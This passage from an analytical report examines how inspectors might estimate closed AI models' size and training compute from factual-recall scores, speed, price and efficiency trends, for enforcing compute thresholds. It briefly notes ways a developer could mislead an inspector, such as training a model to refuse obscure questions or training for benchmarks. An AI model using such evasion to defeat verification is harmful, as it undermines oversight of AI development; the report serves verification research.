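| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | When did settlers found Eliot, Maine? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size unpublished | What is a certain little-known computer scientist's field? |
| 7 | None | Which country is Tadekho Hill in? |

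The Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models, its competitor Moonshot AI makes Kimi K2.5, and Google makes Gemini. On questions about the computer scientists, a model also has to give a detail such as a paper, colleague or employer to get full marks, because it could otherwise do quite well by guessing popular fields.

The fitted line is

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10(size in billions of parameters)

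where 0.159 is Li's published slope and 0.242 follows from the published estimates. Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so the logarithm of its size is (0.826 − 0.242)/0.159, or about 3.67, and its estimated size is about 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

### Measured errors

To test this on models outside the fit, Li left out each of the 93 models in turn, fitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the size of the one left out. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. Li's 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so its upper end is about ten times its lower end.

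Some errors were much larger. The method estimated about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Nemotron's result shows that an estimate from stored facts can exceed a model's real size, although people sometimes describe such estimates as lower bounds. In theory, a model's parameters limit how many facts it can hold, but no model comes close to showing everything it could store on a test like this. The estimate is instead based on a line that describes how much models of each size typically know, so it is too high for a model that recalls unusually many facts for its size.

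The accuracy test was also rather easy to pass. Several of the 93 entries repeat another entry's model with its thinking mode turned on, so leaving out one version could keep the other in the fit. Li excluded some models from the fit because they refused too many questions or had been harmed by post-training, and an inspector may not know whether a closed model belongs in that group. The sizes also range over more than four orders of magnitude, which makes it easier for a line to fit well overall. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.910), but a separate fit to the 41 mixture-of-experts models accounts for only 67%.

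Scores on factual questions still track model size much better than scores on reasoning questions do. Across 30 models with published scores for GPQA Diamond, the difficult science questions from the previous section, size accounted for 52% of the variation in GPQA scores and 90% of the variation in scores on Li's questions. Among models of the same size, GPQA scores also rose by about 2 points a month, while scores on Li's obscure facts hardly changed. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual recall, did nearly as well as Li's questions (90% against 99%), though only ten models had published scores. The advantage seems to come from asking for facts, so other well-made factual tests should share it.

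The slope, by contrast, isn't much steeper than GPQA's, and a 5-point error in the score changes the size estimate by a factor of about 2.

### Three answers for GPT-5.5

The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely online. Two outside researchers then reran the code and found two problems.

One was in the scoring. The first version deducted a point for a wrong answer but nothing for a refusal. Small models often guess when they don't know, so on the hard tiers they could lose more points than they gained. According to the paper, these negative tier scores counted, but the code replaced them with zero. That raised small models' scores and flattened the line, so each tenfold increase in size added about 15 points instead of 28. On a flatter line, GPT-5.5's lead over models of known size implies a much larger gap in parameters.

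The researchers also flagged about 9% of the questions as faulty, mostly because several people or places shared a name. Others had no single right answer, such as when Oxford University was founded. There was teaching at Oxford by 1096, but the university got its charter in 1248.

With both problems corrected, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters. They took the sixfold drop as evidence that the method was unreliable for the largest closed models, and didn't claim that the new figure was the model's real size. The corrected line fitted the open models less well and had a wider prediction interval. But its estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, was closer, at 680 billion instead of the original 3.1 trillion.

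Li accepted the criticism. He replied that his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review, and that he should have reported a range. He also tried a dozen combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, and his estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded at the time that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

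The revision removes the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier score can fall below zero. This ends the dispute over negative scores. The revision also drops 89 faulty questions, leaving 1,311.

| | Wrong answers | Points per tenfold increase in size | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Cost a point, but tier scores stop at zero | 15 | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
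| Outside check | Cost a point, and tier scores can be negative | 28 | 1.5 trillion | 256 billion to 8.3 trillion |
| Revision | Cost nothing | 16 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

The first version's interval didn't include the outside researchers' central estimate. These prediction intervals account for the scatter of models around one line, but not for the different line that another reasonable scoring rule might give. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than any of the three intervals. The three results also use nearly the same questions, so the overlap between their intervals isn't independent confirmation.

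Li dropped the penalty because doing so leaves fewer arbitrary settings, which is a fair reason but not evidence that the resulting sizes are right. A penalty of a quarter of a point fits the open models slightly better, with an R² of 0.936. As the penalty rises from zero to two points, the estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 that thinks for longer, stays between 4.6 and 5.7 trillion parameters, while GPT-4.1 falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion. These comparisons probably still replace negative tier scores with zero, because the slope stays near 16 points at every penalty, whereas it rose to 28 in the outside check. If so, the steady estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro is little help in judging that replacement, which caused the original dispute.

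GPT-5.5 has a clear lead on obscure facts. It got 67% on tier 6, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the fit, got 46% even with thinking mode on. The lead suggests that GPT-5.5 is large, but we can't tell from the data whether it has 2 trillion or 10 trillion parameters.

### Refusals, thinking and training text

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, which corresponds to an estimated 236 billion parameters, with an interval from 74 to 753 billion. The estimates for Anthropic's Opus models fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li rejects the conclusion that the models shrank, because the later versions refuse to answer far more often and the scoring treats "I don't know" as ignorance even if the model could have given the right answer.

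Refusals can greatly lower a model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%. The gap between their scores would correspond to a 22-fold difference in size, which is hard to believe for successive models in the same line. Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure that Sonnet 4 still has the facts stored, but if it does, most of the gap is due to refusals. The computer-science questions may increase refusals, since they include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person.

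A penalty for wrong answers partly corrects for refusals, because it lowers the scores of models that guess wrong but not of models that decline to answer. That's why Opus 4.7's estimate nearly triples under the heaviest penalty. But the correction depends on the size of the penalty, an arbitrary setting that the revision removed. Prompting a model to give its best guess might recover some of the knowledge that refusals hide, and Li lists this as an open question. A developer could make a model look small to an inspector by training it to refuse obscure questions.

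Thinking mode also changes the estimate. Across 30 pairs, turning it on raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points, so Li thinks it helps a model retrieve facts but can't add new ones. But the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That gain would multiply the DeepSeek model's estimated size by 12, although it has 1.6 trillion parameters in either mode. Li's main table gives the higher-scoring version of each model, so it tends to favour models with a thinking mode.

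How many facts a model knows also depends on its training text. Li found that models tend to know a fact if many documents state it, even when the subject is obscure. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and worse on those of towns, perhaps because a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its encyclopedia page. A developer that filtered out such pages, or trained mainly on computer code, would produce a model that knows fewer of these facts at the same size. One that repeated encyclopedia text many times would produce a model that knows more. An inspector with no information about the training text can't correct for either effect.

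### Few known models above a trillion parameters

The line is least reliable for the models that regulators care about most. Only two sizes in the fit reach a trillion parameters: Kimi K2.5 and its close relative K2.6 at about 1 trillion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. An estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 therefore extends the line to about three times the size of the largest model of known size. Kimi K2.5's score is also raised because it was one of the landmarks Li used to sort the questions, and by definition it answered every tier 5 question correctly during that sorting.

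The line may also not stay straight. Each tier should follow its own S-shaped curve, and the average of seven such curves is nearly straight as long as some tier is always on the steep part of its curve. Among the open models, tiers 4 and 5 rose by 30 and 22 points per tenfold increase in size, but tier 6 rose by only 8 and tier 7 by 2. Above a trillion parameters, the easier tiers have little room left to improve, so the line stays straight only if tiers 6 and 7 steepen by about enough to compensate. The line would underestimate the largest models' sizes if those tiers steepen less than that, and overestimate them if they steepen more.

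More large open models would help test whether Li's line holds at large sizes. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot published the model's weights on 26 July 2026. On Li's line, a model of that size should score about 79%. A score well above or below that would show which way the line bends and change the estimates for GPT-5.5 and other top-scoring models.

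### Speed and price

The older way to estimate a closed model's size uses the cost of running it. To generate a token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and for large models this often takes longer than the arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.3 terabytes a second. Reading the whole memory once takes about 24 milliseconds, so a chip that is full of parameters and reads all of them for every token can produce at most about 42 tokens a second for each user. A company can generate tokens faster by spreading the model over more chips, but it then pays for the extra chips and the communication between them. A large model therefore usually can't be both as fast and as cheap as a small one.

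In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) used this reasoning to estimate the size of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that year.

1. Start from a model of supposedly known size. Erdil took GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that OpenAI has never confirmed.
2. Compare speeds and prices. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second for each user, at $10 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate model, managed at most 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.
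3. Calculate how fast and how cheaply a company could run GPT-4, and smaller versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips that cost $3 an hour.
4. Allow for a profit margin and find the version that matches GPT-4o. Erdil settled on about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters.

Erdil thought this estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced about 60 tokens a second at $15 per million tokens, he guessed around 400 billion parameters. Both figures were judgements that he couldn't check against published sizes.

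Li's test gives a partial check on Erdil's estimates. GPT-4o scored 65.4% and GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which on the revised line correspond to about 390 billion and 620 billion parameters. The figure for GPT-4o is within a factor of 2 of Erdil's. But Erdil estimates that GPT-4o is an eighth of GPT-4's size, while Li's line puts it at almost two-thirds. GPT-4o may store unusually many facts for its size, GPT-4 may store unusually few, or Erdil may have overestimated how much OpenAI shrank the model. Li's interval is wide enough to include Erdil's figure for both models, though only just for GPT-4.

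Each of Erdil's inputs can also change without any change in the model. Faster chips raise the speed, and compressing the parameters leaves less data to read. Epoch AI notes that speculative decoding can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost. A method that needs little compute drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once, so it reads its parameters once for several tokens. An inspector who didn't know about this might conclude that the model was about half its real size.

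Price is even less reliable, because a company can set it as it likes. Kimi K3 is a useful comparison because its size is public. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists it at $15 per million output tokens, the same price as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and at 32.9 tokens a second, a little over half of Sonnet's speed. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as Erdil's guess for Sonnet. Erdil may have guessed wrong, but chips and model designs had also changed by 2026, so a rule that linked price to size in 2024 would no longer work. Moonshot also chose not to undercut its rivals on price, whereas DeepSeek had undercut them with R1.

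Speed and price are still useful alongside facts, because the two methods go wrong for different reasons. Refusals affect only the estimate from facts, and better chips affect only the estimate from speed and price. If each method had a 90% interval of a factor of 3.2 and the errors were independent, averaging the two estimates on a logarithmic scale would narrow the interval to a factor of about 2.3. A large disagreement between the estimates would prompt an inspector to look for refusals, new hardware or an unusual design.

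In 2024, researchers also recovered the exact width of some closed models' internal layers from the probabilities that the models' APIs returned, but width alone doesn't determine a model's size.

### From size to training compute

Stored facts indicate a model's total size, but a compute estimate needs its active size. The two differ in a mixture-of-experts model because all the parameters can hold facts, whereas only the active ones do computation for a given token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters, while using just 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's test, total size explained 67% of the variation in scores and active size explained 41%. The outside researchers thought this gap was exaggerated because the active sizes were fairly similar.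 In the first version's held-out tests, the median error was 1.49 with total size and 1.69 with active size.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 shows how much the distinction matters. According to Moonshot, the model has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and its pretraining used 15.5 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 15.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

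Someone who put in the total instead would get

6 × 10^12 × 15.5 × 10^12 ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result is 31 times too high. It puts Kimi K2 far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but pretraining used less than a third of that amount. So even a perfect estimate of total size and the exact number of tokens would have given the wrong legal answer.

Speed and price depend more on the active parameters, but they don't reveal the number directly. A server handles many users at once, and their requests use different experts, so it may have to read most of the model anyway. The cost of processing input tokens is easier to relate to active parameters, because a model processes a whole prompt together and the work is mostly arithmetic, at about two operations per active parameter for each token. But the price can be much higher than that cost. Kimi K3 would need about 2 × 10^17 operations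 for a million input tokens. An H200 running at 40% of its peak could do that in under nine minutes, for about 43 cents at Erdil's $3 an hour. Moonshot charges $3 for those tokens, so an inspector who mistook the price for the cost would infer about 700 billion active parameters instead of 104 billion.

The number of training tokens is also unknown, and it can't be inferred from stored facts or speed. DeepMind's old rule of 20 tokens per parameter is not a reliable way to estimate it. Applied to Kimi K2's active parameters, the rule gives 640 billion tokens, about 1/24 of the actual number.

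These uncertainties multiply. Suppose GPT-5.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, though OpenAI hasn't published its design, and its size is within Li's interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. The share of parameters that are active is 3.2% in Kimi K2, 3.7% in Kimi K3 and 5.5% in DeepSeek-R1. If GPT-5.5's share is between 3.2% and 5.5%, and we guess that it was trained on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining compute could be anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the lowest figure is above the 10^24 limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, but the range extends from below the EU's threshold to above California's.

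## How efficiency gains and later training change the estimate

As explained earlier, benchmark scores give an estimate of effective compute, not of training compute itself. In symbols,

E = C × A

where C is training compute, A is the developer's algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference recipe, and E is effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) pictures this as a line on a chart of capability against compute. A better recipe shifts the line to the left, because the developer needs less compute for the same capability, and A is the size of the shift. Despite its name, algorithmic efficiency includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

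A curve fitted to models that used the reference recipe converts a score into E. Suppose a hidden model's score corresponds to 10^25 FLOP on the curve. The developer could have reached that score with 10^25 FLOP and the reference recipe, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and a recipe four times as efficient, or 10^24 FLOP and a recipe ten times as efficient. Running more benchmarks would give a more precise value for E, but E would still be the product of two unknowns, the training compute and the recipe's efficiency.

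The curve's compute estimate is too high by a factor of A if the hidden model's developer was more efficient than the reference developer, and too low, with A below 1, if it was less efficient. Nobody outside the company can measure A when the training method is secret, so researchers estimate how fast A rises across the field and use that rate to correct older curves.

### How fast efficiency rises

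The best-known estimate is about 3× a year, meaning that each year developers need a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same performance. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly gain of just under 2× to just over 6×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2–6×.

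The study fitted one statistical model to all 231 language models and assumed that every developer was equally efficient at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. With updated data, the confidence interval also widens to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

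Ho and colleagues tried a different method in 2025. They started from their equation capability = k × ln(compute) + b, with the average Llama slope of 0.168 for k. They then calculated b, which rises as recipes improve, for each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is then

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated yearly gain depends heavily on the slope k, which was estimated from only 12 models. The gain is 4× a year with the slope from the Llama 2 models alone and 20× with the slope from Llama 3.1. Including the confidence intervals widens the range to 1× to 50×. When the researchers tracked the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9×.

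The highest of the main estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's proposed treaty. Scher measured how quickly developers match a capability that someone has already reached.

1. Choose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks.
2. List the models that reached this score with less training compute than any earlier model.
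3. Fit a line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope gives the yearly gain at that score.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

Scher got a median gain of 16× a year using models from 2023 to 2025. His average, weighted toward the scores with better data, was 57×, which he rounded to 60×. Gains at individual scores ranged from about 2× to almost 30,000×.

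Epoch AI gives an example of how this method can produce absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. xAI had probably used a less efficient recipe, since the field's methods did not improve fivefold in that month. Treating the difference as a monthly rate of progress would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, over a year.

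A critic made a related objection, that Scher's result was due mainly to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that many people think used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the two models weren't the main cause, but still thought the method unreliable because its results varied so much with choices that shouldn't matter.

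Scher and the critic disagreed less about what would happen next. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that within a year someone would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 20 times less. The critic predicted about 3 × 10^23, or 13 times less, but expected this comparison to overstate real progress, partly because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks. The critic also agreed that 3× was too low for catching up.

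The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is achievable, can often learn from published methods, and can train on the outputs of existing models (distillation, the subject of the next section). Scher includes distilled models because distillation is one way developers catch up, whereas Ho and colleagues try to exclude them. An inspector who suspects that a small group has copied a two-year-old capability should use a catch-up rate, but that rate would probably be too high for a company that is ahead of everyone else.

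Two Alibaba models show how large the savings can be. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did better on most tests but took only about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, an eleventh as much. Part of the improvement came from letting the newer model think before answering. An inspector who used the older model as the reference would have overestimated the newer one's training compute by a factor of at least 11, even though the same company made both.

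In the Epoch AI article, Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves about 10× a year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. If a one-year-old curve gives 10^25 FLOP for a new model, that range puts the actual compute between 2 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. This 25-fold spread reflects only the uncertainty in the efficiency correction and doesn't include any error in the score.

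### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates use the same value of A for small and large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that effective compute is a simple product of compute and efficiency only if progress is "scale-free" in this way. But some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without well-known improvements. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but combining the improvements gave only a 7.9-fold saving.

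The exception was the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. The team compared it with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap widened as the models grew.

The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023. They estimated that, at this scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold. Moving to the Chinchilla balance between model size and data reduced it another 3.7-fold, and all other improvements another 2.6-fold. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. At 10^16 FLOP, the same improvements would have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold.

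If this is right, an inspector has to replace A with A(C), an efficiency that depends on compute. A correction measured on the largest models would be too strong for a small one, so the inspector would underestimate the small model's compute. This matters for MIRI's proposed treaty because its limits are far below the compute of the leading models.

The correction also depends on which older models the curve uses. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. Anyone who fits a curve to recent transformers and then applies a rate measured against LSTMs would correct for progress that the curve already includes.

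The extrapolation is the weak point because none of the models had more than 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI extended the results of an earlier version of the paper to 10^23 FLOP and got a total saving of over 20,000-fold. The gap between that and 3,360-fold shows how sensitive the totals are to the fitted slopes and the chosen scale.

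A critic also argued that the team tested too few improvements. In the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post about the same dispute, the critic counted six tested changes and said the field had produced more than 40, many of them in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. One of these, Muon, is a method for adjusting parameters during training that may roughly halve the compute needed by itself. The researchers replied that their paper covers 2012 to 2023 and that most of the listed changes came later. That is a good defence of the paper as history, but it also makes the paper's estimate of 2.1× a year a poor guide to the efficiency of a model built in 2026.

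The paper also did not test improvements in training data, which may be more important than any of the others. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and a gain of 10× a year would make it about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI doubts that their differences in design could explain so much, and suspects that better data accounts for most of it. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compared model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that data accounted for most of the gain. The experiment was small, though, and Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered much less.

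Whether efficiency gains come from data or design matters to an inspector. If they come mostly from data, a developer could publish a model's entire architecture and still keep secret most of what made it efficient.

### A two-year example

Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today. The table shows how much compute it would take in two years under each of the main estimates, and how MIRI's treaty would treat a new pretraining run of that size.

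| Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years | Under MIRI's treaty | Time until the run falls below 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (2024 study) | 1.1 × 10^24 | Banned | 6.3 years |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10^23 | Allowed with approval and monitoring | 3.9 years |
| 16× (Scher's median) | 3.9 × 10^22 | Allowed with approval and monitoring | 2.5 years |
| 60× (Scher's weighted average) | 2.8 × 10^21 | No approval needed | 1.7 years |

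An inspector who tested any of these four models against today's curve would estimate 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency improved 3× a year, the estimate would be nine times too high, but the inspector would still be right that the run broke the ban. If efficiency improved 60× a year, the estimate would be 3,600 times too high, and the inspector would accuse a developer whose run was too small to need approval.

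*The Closing Window* (2026), which cites efficiency gains of 3× to 60× a year, argues that governments would have to keep lowering a compute threshold as dangerous models needed less compute to train. Eventually, such models would be trainable on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer chip were enough, governing AI through compute would probably no longer work.

The rates could also fall under a treaty, since researchers measured all of them while training runs were growing quickly. If most of the gains come from a few improvements that work best at large scale, a cap at 10^24 FLOP would stop developers from using the gains above that level, and Gundlach and colleagues expect it would also make new improvements of this kind harder to find. The two-year example would then overstate the fall in compute. If most of the gains come from better data, a cap might reduce the rates much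 less.

### Reinforcement learning

Post-training adds compute and capability in a different ratio from pretraining. A fairly small amount of reinforcement learning can teach a model to use long chains of reasoning, which can greatly raise its mathematics and science scores.

Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models did as well on benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond as ordinary models with about ten times their training compute. Epoch AI also cites older research in which individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. But the gains don't grow in proportion to the compute used. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on its pretraining. That was roughly 10^26 FLOP, and Ord thinks it didn't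 improve the model's performance much.

In a made-up example, a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then uses 2 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 7 × 10^23. If the reinforcement learning improves the model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, a curve fitted to ordinary models gives an estimate of 5 × 10^24, about seven times the true total. If it adds almost nothing, the curve gives 5 × 10^23, about 30% too low.

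Under MIRI's treaty, the pretraining in this example would be lawful with approval, but the reinforcement learning would be illegal because it exceeds the separate 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training. The test scores wouldn't show this in either case. In the first case, the inspector would see a model that seems to break the 10^24 limit on training but doesn't. In the second, the inspector would see what looks like a lawful pretraining run. Enforcing a separate limit on post-training would require evidence other than test scores.

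Researchers can't yet fit a separate curve for post-training, because few developers publish how much compute they use for it. Anthropic once gave a figure of 3× a year for post-training gains, but described it as an informal estimate and didn't explain it. Most databases count only pretraining compute, so researchers who fit a curve to that data may attribute the effects of reinforcement learning to pretraining.

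### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest case of a better model that probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that this is very likely, though the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-4.5 was mainly a bigger pretraining run, while for GPT-5 OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

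Estimating training compute from test scores would put GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues use. With their average slope and no allowance for better methods, the difference implies that GPT-5 used about 28 times as much compute. With the slopes from the different Llama generations, the factor ranges from 16 to over 100. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, in which case even the lowest estimate is too high by a factor of at least 16.

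The same kind of curve seems to work well for GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post, fits a curve to the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released over about eight months in 2024. The post assumes GPT-4.5 had ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and finds that its scores are about where the Llama trend predicts, or a little higher. So a pretraining curve can give a sensible answer for a model that is better mainly because of pretraining, but fail on the same company's next model.

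An inspector might not know which kind of model they are looking at. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining if it had continued the pattern of earlier GPT models. An inspector who knew only the model's name and place in the series could easily have guessed a similar figure. Assuming that newer models use less compute would be no better, because Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably not repeat it.

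### Extra thinking as a substitute for training

A developer can also let a model do more computation when it answers. This inference compute doesn't count toward training compute when the model is only answering users. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 because it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. A threshold for training compute would miss such a model, and an inspector who estimated its training compute from its scores would overestimate it by a factor of 1,000.

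Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested how far this substitution goes. MIRI published the analysis as part of a fellowship programme, but it doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views. Ruiloba Portilla collected public results from benchmarks including GPQA Diamond, grouped the models by training compute and by the number of tokens they produced during the test, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

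To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed around 111,000 tokens for the test, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The analysis describes this as trading 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order of magnitude less training. That would be a 25-fold increase in tokens, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure fits an earlier estimate that cutting training compute tenfold requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

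An inspector could improve an estimate by recording how many tokens the model used and comparing the model with known models that used about as many. A score of 70% alone is consistent with both amounts of training compute, but the same score with 111,000 tokens points to the larger one. Tokens are only a rough measure of inference compute, though, because a large model does more computation per token.

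The data also suggest that extra thinking can't replace training indefinitely. Scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied, and models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. This makes Ord's thousandfold example look unlikely with current methods. However, the levelling-off point has generally moved to higher token counts over time, so a 2026 measurement of how much training a given amount of thinking can replace might be wrong a year later.

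The exchange rate between training compute and additional thinking also varies by task. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model used about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional thinking as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests how well models use tools to help customers, the smaller one gained more. The analysis has few models in each group and uses estimated training compute for most of the closed ones, so an inspector shouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

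Developers can also let a model work on problems for a long time, keep the best answers, and train a new model to produce such answers quickly. DeepMind did this repeatedly with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. By the end, the program played at a professional standard without searching ahead, and was far stronger than any human when it did search. Ord considers it unclear whether repeated rounds would work as well for language models. If they do, the final model could score highly even with thinking turned off, and the inspector's adjustment for tokens would not help. A curve based on each model's final training run would also leave out the large amount of compute used to produce the answers.

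### Training for the test

A developer can raise a model's score, and with it the compute estimate, by training the model on material that resembles the benchmark. The model may learn the format of the questions, the kind of reasoning they need, or the answers themselves if those have leaked onto the internet.

Such training also affects estimates of yearly efficiency gains. Developers of newer models have had more time to prepare for a benchmark, so part of the apparent gain over older models may come from preparation. The index in Scher's analysis includes tests in which models use tools over many steps. Hardly anyone was training models for such tasks two years earlier, so the older models look weak for their compute and the newer ones look efficient.

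It's hard to say how much of this an inspector should subtract. Training on a wide range of programming problems raises programming scores, but it also makes the model better at programming, which is a real gain in efficiency. Memorizing 500 test questions raises scores without that gain. Ho doesn't give a number, but he thinks such targeting should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

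Questions that the developer has never seen would reveal memorization. If a model scores 80% on a public test and 60% on an unpublished one of the same difficulty, the inspector should use the 60%. On a test with GPQA Diamond's average slope, the 20-point difference would change the compute estimate by a factor of almost 50. New questions in the same style would not reveal that a developer had trained heavily on that style, so the inspector would also need tasks of a different kind. Each new test needs its own curve relating scores to training compute, which requires running the test on many models whose training compute is known.

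### Refitting the curve

Analysts can keep the curve current by refitting it every few months to recent open-weight models whose developers publish their size and number of training tokens. Once several of these models use a new design or a better public dataset, the curve includes its effect, so analysts don't have to guess a yearly gain for improvements that have already spread. Refitting also updates the comparison for benchmarks that many developers have started to train for.

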